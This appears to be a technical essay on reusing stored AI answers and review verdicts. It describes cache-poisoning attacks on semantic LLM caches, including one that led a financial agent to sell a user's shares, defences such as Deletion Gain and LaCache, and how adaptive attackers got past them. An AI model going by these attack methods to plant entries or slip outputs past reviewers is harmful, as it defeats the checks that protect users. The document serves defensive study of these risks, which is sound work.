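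*From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 50 ordinary questions would retrieve answers planted in a cache. Even without access to the cache's embedding model, the attacks caused 83–87% of the questions to retrieve a planted entry. On commercial caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the figure was 78–88%. In one demonstration, a user asked a financial agent about market news, and a planted entry made the agent sell shares from the user's account.

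### Why tolerant keys collide

An exact-match cache compares cryptographic hashes. Baier and Breitinger, in *Security Aspects of Piecewise Hashing in Computer Forensics*, describe the "avalanche effect" in these hashes, in which changing one bit of a file gives every bit of its hash a 50% chance of changing. In a 256-bit hash, an average of 128 bits change, whether the edit was a comma or a whole page. An adversary who edits a file therefore can't tell whether its hash is getting closer to the one they want. This helps make a good hash collision-resistant, which means that nobody can in practice find two different inputs with the same hash.

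Unlike a cryptographic hash, an embedding must place different texts close together to recognise a reworded question, and a small edit should usually move it only a little. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* argues that this tolerance conflicts with collision resistance. If a key tolerates more rewording, more texts match it, and an adversary has a better chance of finding a harmful one among them.

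The paper also gives a lower limit on wrong matches. If a stored result is right for a share *v* of all new cases but matches a share *h*, at least

1 − *v*/*h*

of its matches are wrong. An approval that is valid for 2% of outputs but matches 5% of them is wrong for at least 60% of its matches. Loosening the threshold raises *h* and leaves *v* unchanged. However, the formula counts wrong matches without showing how hard they are to find, and it sets no useful limit when *h* is smaller than *v*.

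The conflict is also less absolute than the paper suggests. If software normalizes an output before hashing it, as the decision cache does, the key tolerates known harmless differences and still resists collisions. The conflict arises when a key has to tolerate differences that nobody listed in advance, and the need to do so is the main reason for using embeddings.

### Why a low error rate gives little protection

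An error rate is an average over the cases that ordinary use produces. Suppose a cache reuses 100,000 approvals and 100 of them, or 0.1%, are false. An adversary who finds a harmful change that matches an approval can submit it five times and succeed every time. The error rate rises only to 0.105%, so an operator who watches the average won't notice the attack.

The guarantees for similarity caches don't cover this situation, because they depend on new cases coming from the same source as the old ones. The break-even calculation also fails, because it uses the average loss from an ordinary mistake, and an adversary chooses the mistakes that do the most damage.

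Raising the similarity threshold solves only part of the problem. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang and colleagues raised it until the cache rejected 5% of valid matches. This blocked 95.5% of the planted entries with oddly worded text, but only 24.0% of those that read like short, ordinary questions. No threshold can block a harmful match while accepting a valid one that is less similar, so they looked for a different signal.

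### Deletion Gain and the Answer Check

The planted cache entries that Zhang and colleagues studied combine a rewording of the question the attacker wants to intercept, which produces the match, with extra text that leads the model to the wrong answer. The extra text changes the embedding so little that the cache still matches the two questions, but removing it should make the stored question match the victim's more closely.

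Deletion Gain measures this improvement. For a stored question *k* and a new question *q*, it is

DG(*k*, *q*) = max cos(*s*, *q*) − cos(*k*, *q*),

where cos is the similarity of two embeddings and the maximum is over many shortened versions *s* of the stored question. In one example, a user asked when a man named Samuel Blackwell had died. The planted question asked the same thing but also contained a false year. Its similarity to the user's question was 0.974 with the year and 0.996 without it. The gain of 0.022 was well above the limit of about 0.003, so Deletion Gain raised a warning. With an honest rewording of a question about John Adams's wife, every deletion lowered the similarity.

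The software can't identify the extra words in advance, so it tries many possibilities. It divides the stored question into four equal parts and, separately, into two-word pieces, then tests every unbroken run of pieces except the whole question. With *m* pieces there are *m*(*m* + 1)/2 − 1 such runs, so six pieces give 20.

The search doesn't have to find the exact boundary of the extra text. Zhang and colleagues prove that if removing exactly the extra text would raise the similarity by γ, then a shortened version whose embedding is within a distance ε of the ideal one raises it by at least γ − ε. If γ is 0.03 and ε is 0.01, the gain is at least 0.02. The proof doesn't guarantee that the search will find a version that close.

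Harmless phrases can also produce a gain. If a stored question begins with "please tell me", removing those words makes it more similar to the same question asked without them. Used alone, Deletion Gain rejected 48–94% of valid matches whose stored questions contained polite or otherwise harmless instructions.

The Answer Check reduces these false alarms by testing whether the removed text influenced the stored answer. It measures how much the removal lowers the similarity between the stored question and the stored answer. It also looks for removed words that appear in the answer but not in the new question. A large enough drop or a single such word triggers a warning, but the cache refuses the match only if Deletion Gain has also given a warning. In the Blackwell example, the stored answer repeated the false year. In an example with "please tell me", the answer contained none of the removed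 words, so the cache could reuse it. Across questions with harmless instructions, the Answer Check cut false alarms to 6–13%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two checks together on three classes of planted entries, 2,396 in all, with the limits set to reject about 5% of ordinary valid matches. The checks blocked 82.0%, 95.6% and 98.2% of the entries in the three classes. In the class hardest to detect, the share of entries that delivered a wrong answer fell from 30.0% to 0.6%. It fell this far because most of the entries the checks missed had never made the model give the wrong answer.

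The checks also take only about a tenth of a millisecond or less per match, because the cache prepares the shortened versions when it stores an entry. An AI judge that compared the two questions took 4.4 seconds and blocked 72.3% of the hardest class. Reducing false alarms weakens the checks' protection. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, the checks blocked 57.9% of the hardest class.

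Attackers who knew about the defence did somewhat better. In one test, the attacker knew the rule and its limits and saw the Deletion Gain score of every attempt. The defence cut this attacker's success rate from 26.2% of targets to 2.5%. For another attacker, who knew the exact wording of the victim's future question, it cut the success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%.

Zhang and colleagues explain these results by arguing that extra text that is harder to isolate also tends to influence the answer less. That seems right for the attacks they tried, but the attacker who saw the scores had only two rounds of attempts. The share of matching attempts that got past the defence and delivered the wrong answer rose from about 0.1% in the first round to 0.4% in the second. There were only 17 successes in total, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it remains unclear how a more persistent attacker would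 do.

The defence also assumes that the model answers every honest rewording correctly and that the key contains everything the attacker wrote. But some caches use only the last message of a conversation as the key, so the text that steers the answer may be in an earlier message that neither check examines.

### LaCache

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer instead of the question, because an attacker fully controls the question but only indirectly controls the model's reply. When a new question matches a stored one, a model writes the first 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of a fresh answer. The cache compares this opening with the stored answer's opening and reuses the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. Otherwise, the model completes the fresh answer.

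This method has a mathematical guarantee, provided that the harmful answer is far from the genuine one in meaning and the openings preserve enough of that distance. For example, if the full answers are 0.60 apart, where 0 means identical, and the openings preserve 80% of that distance, the openings are 0.48 apart. Suppose the matching method mistakes texts more than 0.30 apart for a match with probability at most *p*. LaCache then detects the attack with probability at least 1 − *p*, however the attacker words the question. Liang and colleagues found no such mistakes among 500 random pairs, so *p* appears to be very small.

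The weak point of LaCache's guarantee is its assumptions. More than 95% of the harmful answers measured were far enough from the genuine ones, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rest. A short factual error can also closely resemble the truth. In one of the paper's examples, the false answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia had a similarity of 0.824 to the opening of the genuine answer. The limit for those models was 0.70, so LaCache would have accepted the false answer.

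LaCache defended very well against answers that differed more. Liang and colleagues tested two attacks on four combinations of language model and embedding model, counting only planted entries that contained the harmful answer the attacker wanted. LaCache cut the share of these entries that matched their target from 79–95% to 0–4%. It also cut the share of honest rewordings that could reuse an answer from 95–100% to 85–93%. Another attack was harder to stop, and 14% of its entries still matched.

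Zhang and colleagues later tested LaCache on their own planted entries. The table shows the share of entries that delivered a wrong or harmful answer with each method's false-alarm rate capped at 5%.

| Method | Short, fluent entries | Longer, fluent entries | Oddly worded entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Stricter similarity threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| AI judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
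| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

LaCache blocked only 39.3% of the short entries and 36.8% of the longer ones, because many of the wrong answers had nearly the same wording as the right ones. Both the comparison and the class of short entries come from the paper that introduced Deletion Gain, so the results may favour that method. But the longer entries came from an earlier attack by other researchers, and LaCache did worst on those.

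Liang and colleagues also tried attacks designed to pass both of LaCache's checks. One method failed in all 200 attempts, and another succeeded in four of 200. An attack that placed the harmful content after the opening succeeded in 15–17% of attempts. In 29 of 34 successful cases, the harmful text followed the genuine answer, often contradicting it. Liang and colleagues argue that this makes the answer implausible. A human reader might well notice the contradiction, but an agent that acts on the whole answer might not.

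### Using these defences for verdicts

Both defences would need changes before they could protect stored approvals. The suspicious text in an answer cache is in the stored question, but when an adversary tries to inherit an approval, the suspicious text is in the new output, because the approved output may be harmless. Deletion Gain would have to shorten the new output instead and measure whether this moves it closer to the approved one. If it does, the reviewer may never have seen the removed part.

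The software could not prepare those shortened versions in advance, but embedding them would still take far less work than a human review. This approach would also flag honest additions, which is acceptable for approvals because somebody should look at new code anyway. It would miss the altered clean-up script, because changing `+30` to `-30` replaces a character without adding anything, so a deletion might not bring the new script closer to the approved one.

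The Answer Check has little to evaluate if the stored judgment is only the word "approve". With LaCache, checking the opening of a fresh verdict would mean running a new AI review, because the opening is practically the whole verdict.

Comparing the openings of two programs would be a poor substitute, because many programs begin with the same standard lines and the harmful part can come much later.

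### Simpler remedies and their costs

Reusing an approval only when the new output matches exactly removes the problem of deceptive near-duplicates. The lookup key has to cover the entire output and use a modern hash function such as SHA-256, because researchers have produced collisions for the older MD5 and SHA-1. Exact matches are rare among pull requests, so few of their approvals can be reused.

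An operator can also keep a separate store for each user. Microsoft documents a setting in its answer cache that separates entries by customer subscription. One customer then can't plant an answer for another, but the cache finds fewer matches and may store the same answer many times. *MeanCache* found that people often repeat their own questions, so some reuse would remain.

Keeping a separate store of verdicts for each person protects their good changes from rejections that somebody else planted. It doesn't stop an adversary who submits both the harmless change and the harmful one, because both use the same store.

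Limiting which verdicts the cache can reuse protects better against planted approvals. Reviewers could judge everyone's changes as usual, but the cache would store only approvals of changes from trusted sources. TikTok restricts its seed videos in a similar way. Such limits take staff time and reduce reuse, and they fail if an adversary gains control of a trusted account or agent.

Automatic screening of new entries takes fewer resources but is much less effective. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a filter for unnatural text blocked fewer than 5% of the fluent entries. They also tried adding a secret string to every text before embedding it, so that outsiders could not predict which texts would match. This blocked all the oddly worded entries, but only 37.5% of the short fluent ones and 61.4% of the longer ones.

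Limiting the number of attempts helps if each has only a small chance of success. If that chance is *q*, the probability that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*.

For two attacks on LaCache, *q* was about 0.4% and 0.6%, so an attacker would need roughly 125–165 attempts for an even chance of success. An operator could notice so many similar submissions from one account. The calculation assumes the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts, so the cache should reveal as little as possible about why a match failed. Response time can also reveal whether a match occurred, because a stored result usually arrives faster than a fresh one.

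### Looser matching for rejections than for approvals

Similarity is more useful for finding bad outputs than for clearing good ones. Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues make this point about computer files in *Approximate Matching* (2014), a guide from the US standards agency NIST. Software can flag anything that closely resembles a known harmful file. But a version of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, would closely resemble the genuine program even if somebody had added a secret way in.

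Exact matching has the opposite weakness. Baier and Breitinger point out that changing one irrelevant bit gets a harmful file past a list of exact hashes. An operator should therefore reuse an approval only for an exact match, but reuse a rejection for similar outputs too. The operator can also extend a rejection by training a filter on imitations of the rejected output, as in *Rapid Response*.

Loose matching doesn't stop every evasion. Baier and Breitinger showed that an adversary could get a file past a popular similarity method without changing what the file meant or did. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that three systems for recognising banned images resisted evasion notably well when attackers could not see how they worked and could alter the image only within realistic limits. But *Learning to Break Deep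 Perceptual Hashing* (2021) had already shown that attackers could make different images produce the same hash in one of the three, Apple's NeuralHash, which could cause the system to flag harmless images.

Because of such collisions, the system should send outputs that loosely match a past rejection to a human reviewer instead of rejecting them automatically. Otherwise, an adversary could still block a security fix by planting rejections. If loose matching flags 3% of 10,000 outputs and each review costs $2, the extra reviews cost $600. An adversary could raise that cost by planting many rejections, so the operator should also limit how many one source can add.

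The two rules will sometimes conflict. Once a reviewer has rejected the script that deletes recent backups, loose matching will also flag the approved script that deletes old ones. The operator can let the exact approval take precedence if it is still valid and the later rejection gives no reason to doubt it. An adversary can't use this exception to get the altered script through, because the exception applies only to the text the reviewer approved.

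## How one wrong judgment spreads and how audits catch it

An honest mistake can also spread through reuse. A reviewer's misjudgment usually affects only one output, but if the system stores the verdict, it repeats the mistake on every matching output until somebody removes the entry.

### The Colombian police cartoon

Meta keeps "Media Matching Service banks", which hold hashes of images and videos that its reviewers have judged. When a post matches an entry, the software can delete the post, add a warning screen or, if the entry is in a bank of harmless material, leave the post alone. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital-rights group, said the banks probably use perceptual hashes. These still match if somebody rotates a picture or adds a watermark, but probably not after larger edits, such as overlaying text.

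In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, an outside panel that can overturn Meta's decisions on posts, ruled on a post that was removed because of one reviewer's mistake. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating and kicking a person on the ground, with words that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". The cartoon broke none of Meta's rules, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to a bank meant for material about criminal organisations. In January 2022, software matched the post to the bank and removed it. By then the post had been seen three times, and nobody had reported it.

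The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal but gave a new reason, that the cartoon incited violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

The bank had also removed other copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of the removals, and 210 of the appeals succeeded. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, where it could cause further removals.

The removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to a Meta engineering team at about the time the user's post came down, but a month later the image was still in the bank. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reassessing the image. Meta restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties on the users' accounts only after the Board took up the case, which came from one of the five users whose appeals had failed.

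The total number of removals is still not public. Meta counted them for the Board but barred the Board from publishing the figure, arguing that the figure did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching systems.

### Why two reviewers were not enough

To prevent wrong entries, Meta already required two reviewers to agree before an image was added to this kind of bank. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake, so it is unclear whether two people made the same error or the rule was not applied.

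On appeal, reviewers wrongly upheld 5 of the 215 removals, or 2.3%. If two reviewers each had that chance of misjudging the cartoon, and their errors were independent, both would misjudge it about once in 1,850 tries. But reviewers' errors are often not independent. Two people who don't know Colombian politics could both mistake a satirical crest for the emblem of an armed group.

Even with independent errors, storing a verdict changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose users post 1,000 copies of the cartoon. If a different person reviewed each copy, they would wrongly remove about 23. With a bank and two reviewers, the system would wrongly remove all 1,000 copies about once in 1,850 times and otherwise none, for an average of about half a copy. A mistake that large should be easier to notice and correct, because many complaints would concern the same entry, but at Meta this didn't happen.

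### Circuit breakers and Meta's response

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta review a bank entry again when many users appeal the removals it causes and many of those appeals succeed. It also recommended that Meta limit how long a wrong entry can stay in the bank after being flagged for a new review, and that it publish error rates for wrong entries under each content rule.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to carry out the first two recommendations in part. It expected more of the teams that run the banks to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker". Unlike an alert, which somebody has to act on, the breaker itself pauses a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Reviewers then decide whether the entry should stay in the bank.

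The ratio matters because a few appeals will succeed against even a correct entry if enough people complain. If reviewers wrongly grant 2% of appeals, 1,000 appeals against a correct entry will produce about 20 successes. Only five appeals over the cartoon failed, so at least five of the first ten must have succeeded. A breaker set to trip at five successes out of ten would have spared more than 200 users from having to appeal, as long as the appeals were decided one after another.

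Meta said that for some established banks, teams already pulled out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for a possible new review. It was also testing a "hygiene sweep", a tool that uses appeals to look for patterns in the causes of wrong removals. When reviewers find that a banked image is harmless, they move it to an "ignore" bank so the software leaves later copies alone.

Meta refused the third recommendation, arguing that error rates for individual banks could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a reason to publish the rate after corrections as well, but a weak reason to publish neither rate. In the cartoon's case, the later step was the appeal, which corrected 210 posts but not the entry.

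Progress on the other two was slow. In a report on its work with the Board, Meta (2023) wrote that some teams had begun small tests and that the auditing systems for newer banks were still in training. Time limits for new reviews would probably continue to differ from bank to bank. Social Media Today reported that Meta said in 2025 it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. That figure covers all enforcement, so it can't show whether the banks improved. Meta had also changed its approach that January to allow more speech, and a company that removes fewer posts will usually remove fewer by mistake.

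Appeals are also a weaker check if they go to the same kind of system that made the mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. If both systems learned from the same past verdicts, the second could easily repeat the first one's error.

### Wrong entries and wrong matches

A correct entry can also do harm if the software matches it to the wrong things. In 2026, the chat service Discord banned more than 8,000 users over harmless pictures, including chessboards and Minecraft screenshots (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord's software had flagged the pictures because they resembled known harmful material. A staff member was supposed to check each match before Discord acted.

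Windows Central quotes Discord as saying that the software should only have paused a user's uploads during that check. After a false match, a bug instead made the software ban the account and stopped it from lifting the ban automatically.

The remedy depends on whether the stored judgment or the matching was wrong. Removing the cartoon from the bank solved Meta's problem, while stricter matching would have done little because exact copies would still have matched. At Discord, removing the entries that had matched chessboards might have let harmful images through, so the matching needed correction instead. Meta said some of its teams were building a tool to tell these two kinds of error apart. Meta has also had matching errors. In early 2022, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology, it restored more than 413,000 items that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged.

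### Why wrong approvals need random audits

All of these mistakes hurt somebody who had a reason to complain. But when a system wrongly reuses an approval, whoever submitted the output gets what they wanted, and the people it may harm often don't know the approval exists. Suppose a cache reuses an approval for code that writes customers' card numbers to a log. The agent's task succeeds, the tests pass, and the first complaint may come only after somebody steals the log.

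A circuit breaker that relies on appeals would never trip in this case. The operator has to audit for wrong approvals by choosing some matching outputs at random and sending them for fresh review instead of reusing the verdict.

To measure how common errors are, the operator has to choose the cases for audit at random. Reviewers can also search where they expect mistakes, which finds more of them for the same work. Meta does this for removals with a system that ranks likely mistakes for extra review. After it changed the ranking in 2022, Meta reported a "multifold increase" in the number of decisions that this review overturned. But the overall error rate can't be calculated from these reviews alone, because the cases were chosen for being likely mistakes. It makes sense to do both kinds of audit and keep the results separate.

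Random audits are slow to find any particular bad entry. If the operator audits a random 5% of matches, an average of 19 matches to an entry will pass before one is audited. A wrong approval that matches five outputs has only a 23% chance of being audited, and it takes 59 matches to raise that chance to 95%. An adversary who has planted an approval and needs to use it only once has a 95% chance of avoiding an audit. The operator can improve these odds by always auditing the first match to a new entry, and by auditing more often where a mistake would do serious harm.

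### How much a clean audit proves

If the audits find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. Suppose a share *p* of reused verdicts is wrong. The chance that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. With 300 audits, *p* is about 1%. If 1% or more of the reused verdicts were wrong, 300 audits would come back clean less than 5% of the time, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

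Proving a very low error rate is expensive. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of reused verdicts are wrong takes about 3,000 audits that find no errors, which would cost $6,000 at $2 each. An operator who reuses only 2,000 verdicts a year could review them all for less.

*PseuDRAGON* (2026) shows how little a small, error-free sample can prove. The system finds personal information in financial databases so that it can be disguised, and it reuses people's past decisions about which columns are sensitive. In one test, it reused decisions for 83 of 92 columns and made no errors. If those 83 were a random sample of independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.5%.

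A stricter test removed all stored decisions about columns with the same name as the one being judged. Rules based on past decisions then labelled 39 columns, again without error, but these columns had only 12 different names. If the system tends to be right or wrong about all columns with the same name, the test is closer to 12 independent cases than 39, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 22%.

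Only eight of the 39 columns contained personal information. The most harmful mistake is to label such a column as safe, because that leaves the information visible. With no such mistakes in eight columns, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, even if all eight results were independent. A verdict cache has the same problem when few of its audited outputs are bad or many are near-copies of one another.

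### Estimating the errors that audits missed

When audits do find errors, the operator can estimate how many others got through. The Surplus cache does this for stored answers, and the calculation applies to verdicts without any change. If φ is the share of matches that the operator audits, the estimate is

missed errors = (1 − φ)/φ × errors found.

When the operator audits 5% of matches (φ = 5%), 19 go through unaudited for each one audited, so the multiplier is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Four errors found therefore imply about 76 missed. If φ were 20%, the multiplier would be 4.

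Cui and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased, or right on average. If a match's stored verdict is wrong, there is a 5% chance that the operator audits it and adds 19 to the estimate, so the average addition is 0.95. There is a 95% chance that the match goes through unaudited and adds 1 to the number of missed errors, so the average addition there is also 0.95. Because these averages are equal for every wrong match, their totals are equal too.

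This argument doesn't depend on how common errors are or when they occur. If an agent moves from documentation to payment code and the share of wrong matches rises from 0.1% to 3%, each wrong match still has a 5% chance of an audit. An error rate measured before the move would be far too low afterwards. However, the estimate counts errors over the whole period, so a sudden rise may be hard to see in a long-running total. Also calculating the estimate for each week would help an operator catch the rise early.

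The selection has to be random. If busy reviewers skip auditing long code changes, errors in those changes will be missing from the count. The operator can audit some kinds of output more often, but then has to use a different multiplier for each kind. An error found where the operator audits half of all matches stands for one missed error, while an error found at a 5% audit rate stands for 19.

An estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single case. When a 5% audit finds four errors, the number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 200. The spread depends on the number of wrong matches and the audit rate. With 80 wrong matches, the estimate is typically off by about 39 at a 5% audit rate and by about 18 at 20%.

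The formula also assumes that the audit happens before the verdict takes effect, so that the audited errors do no harm. If the operator audits approvals after the code has gone live, the four errors found in the audit also went live, and the estimated total is 4/0.05, or 80.

### When the auditors are wrong

The estimate counts disagreements with the auditors, and auditors make mistakes. If they overlook a fifth of the wrong verdicts and never flag a correct one, then finding four errors implies that the audited cases contained five. The number missed is therefore about 95 instead of 76.

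False alarms usually distort the result more, because most reused verdicts are right. Suppose 1% of reused verdicts are wrong, and auditors overlook 20% of these and wrongly dispute 2% of the correct ones. The audits will report an error rate of

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.8%,

nearly three times the true rate. If the operator knows how often auditors make each kind of mistake, the rate can be corrected:

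true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − overlooked share − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this is 0.0078/0.78, or 1%. The operator can measure the auditors' mistakes by slipping in cases that several careful reviewers already agree on. Otherwise, a second review of each disputed verdict would remove many of the false alarms but would not find the errors the first auditor missed.

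Random mistakes in the feedback also reduce the savings from reuse. Cui and colleagues reversed some of the right-or-wrong labels that the Surplus cache received for its stored answers. Surplus stayed within its error budget in all nine tests, but its average hit rate was 7.4% with 5% of the labels reversed and 5.1% with 10%. Most stored answers were right, so most reversals probably marked a right answer as wrong and led the cache to reuse answers less often.

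Auditors should not see the stored verdict before they give their own. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a moderator who knows a post has matched banked material may be more inclined to remove it. If the same thing happens in an audit, the auditor will tend to agree with the stored verdict, and the measured error rate will be too low.

### Why high agreement can hide bad approvals

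When fresh reviewers approve 95% of outputs, two unrelated verdicts with that approval rate agree 90.5% of the time by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). A cache that approved everything would agree with fresh reviewers 95% of the time while catching no bad outputs.

The table shows how a cache could reach 96% agreement and still be unsafe. It gives the results of 1,000 imaginary audits.

| | Fresh review: approve | Fresh review: reject | Total |
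|---|---|---|---|
| Reused verdict: approve | 940 | 30 | 970 |
| Reused verdict: reject | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The two verdicts agreed in 960 cases, but the cache approved 30 (60%) of the 50 outputs that fresh reviewers rejected. 3.1% of the cache's approvals and 33% of its rejections were wrong.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by the formula

(actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

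Here the chance agreement is 92.3%, so kappa is 0.48, which is a much better warning than the raw agreement of 96%. Kappa would be 0 for the cache that approved everything. But it treats both kinds of error alike, so an operator still needs separate error rates for approvals and rejections. The share of approvals that are wrong goes into the break-even calculation, and the share of bad outputs that are approved shows how much protection remains.

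The share of bad outputs that the cache approves is the hardest to measure. If 5% of outputs are bad, 300 random audits will include only about 15 bad ones. Even if the cache had rejected all 15, it could still be approving up to 18% of bad outputs. The operator can also slightly alter outputs that reviewers have already rejected, add them to the stream, and count how many the cache approves. This quickly gives a larger sample, but it covers only the kinds of failure someone thought to include, so random audits are still necessary.

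### Undoing a bad entry

When an audit or appeal confirms that an approval was wrongly reused, the operator should suspend that entry immediately and send new matches to fresh review. One confirmed error is enough, because suspension adds only a few extra reviews. Suspending a rejection is riskier because, if the rejection is correct, harmful outputs can get through while reviewers check it, and an adversary might organise a wave of appeals to make that happen. Automatic suspension of a rejection should therefore require several successful appeals, and a person should review new matches during the suspension.

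The operator next has to find every earlier decision that relied on the entry. If a cache has reused the approval of the card-number code in 40 services, the records written at each reuse should identify all 40. Without such records, the operator would have to search for similar code, and the search might not find the same matches if the threshold or the embedding model had changed since.

The records can also help identify what went wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues list three possible faults: the key did not distinguish between different cases, the software reached the action by a route that the approval step did not cover, or an automatic rule approved cases that its checks could not assess. In their replay of translation decisions, they used the records to trace the added disagreement to one such rule. They have not tested how well the records support an actual reversal.

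If the original verdict was wrong and the later outputs are the same in every way that matters, the operator can reverse all the decisions together. If the outputs were wrongly matched, some of the reused verdicts may still be right, so each needs a fresh review. Reviewers should start with the verdicts that could do the most damage if wrong.

Reversing a decision may not undo its effects. Meta had to cancel account penalties as well as restore posts, and Discord's bug kept users banned because clearing a picture did not unlock the account. The effects of a wrong approval are often harder to undo. Deleting the faulty code from 40 services stops new card numbers from reaching the logs, but somebody also has to erase the old logs and find out who has read them.

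The wrong verdict may also have spread beyond the cache. If developers used it to train a reward model or classifier, they should correct the label and retrain, because deleting the cache entry leaves the model unchanged. If judges used it as a precedent, the operator should correct the precedent library and check the cases where they cited it.

A corrected verdict is worth storing because another reviewer could otherwise make the same mistake. Meta's "ignore" banks do this for harmless images. But each entry is a stored approval, so it should apply only to exact copies of the image.

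All of this is easier if the operator forbids chains of reuse, in which a reused verdict becomes the source for another. With similarity matching, the last output in a chain can be very different from the one a person judged. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings. Five such steps in the same direction add up to about 91 degrees, so the last output could have a similarity of roughly zero to the first, even though every match passed the threshold.

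Errors also add up along a chain. If each link has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, ten links have about a 10% chance of including at least one error. Exact matching prevents the outputs from drifting apart, but an old approval could still last indefinitely if each reuse counted as a new decision and reset the expiry date. The expiry date should be based on when a person last reviewed the output.
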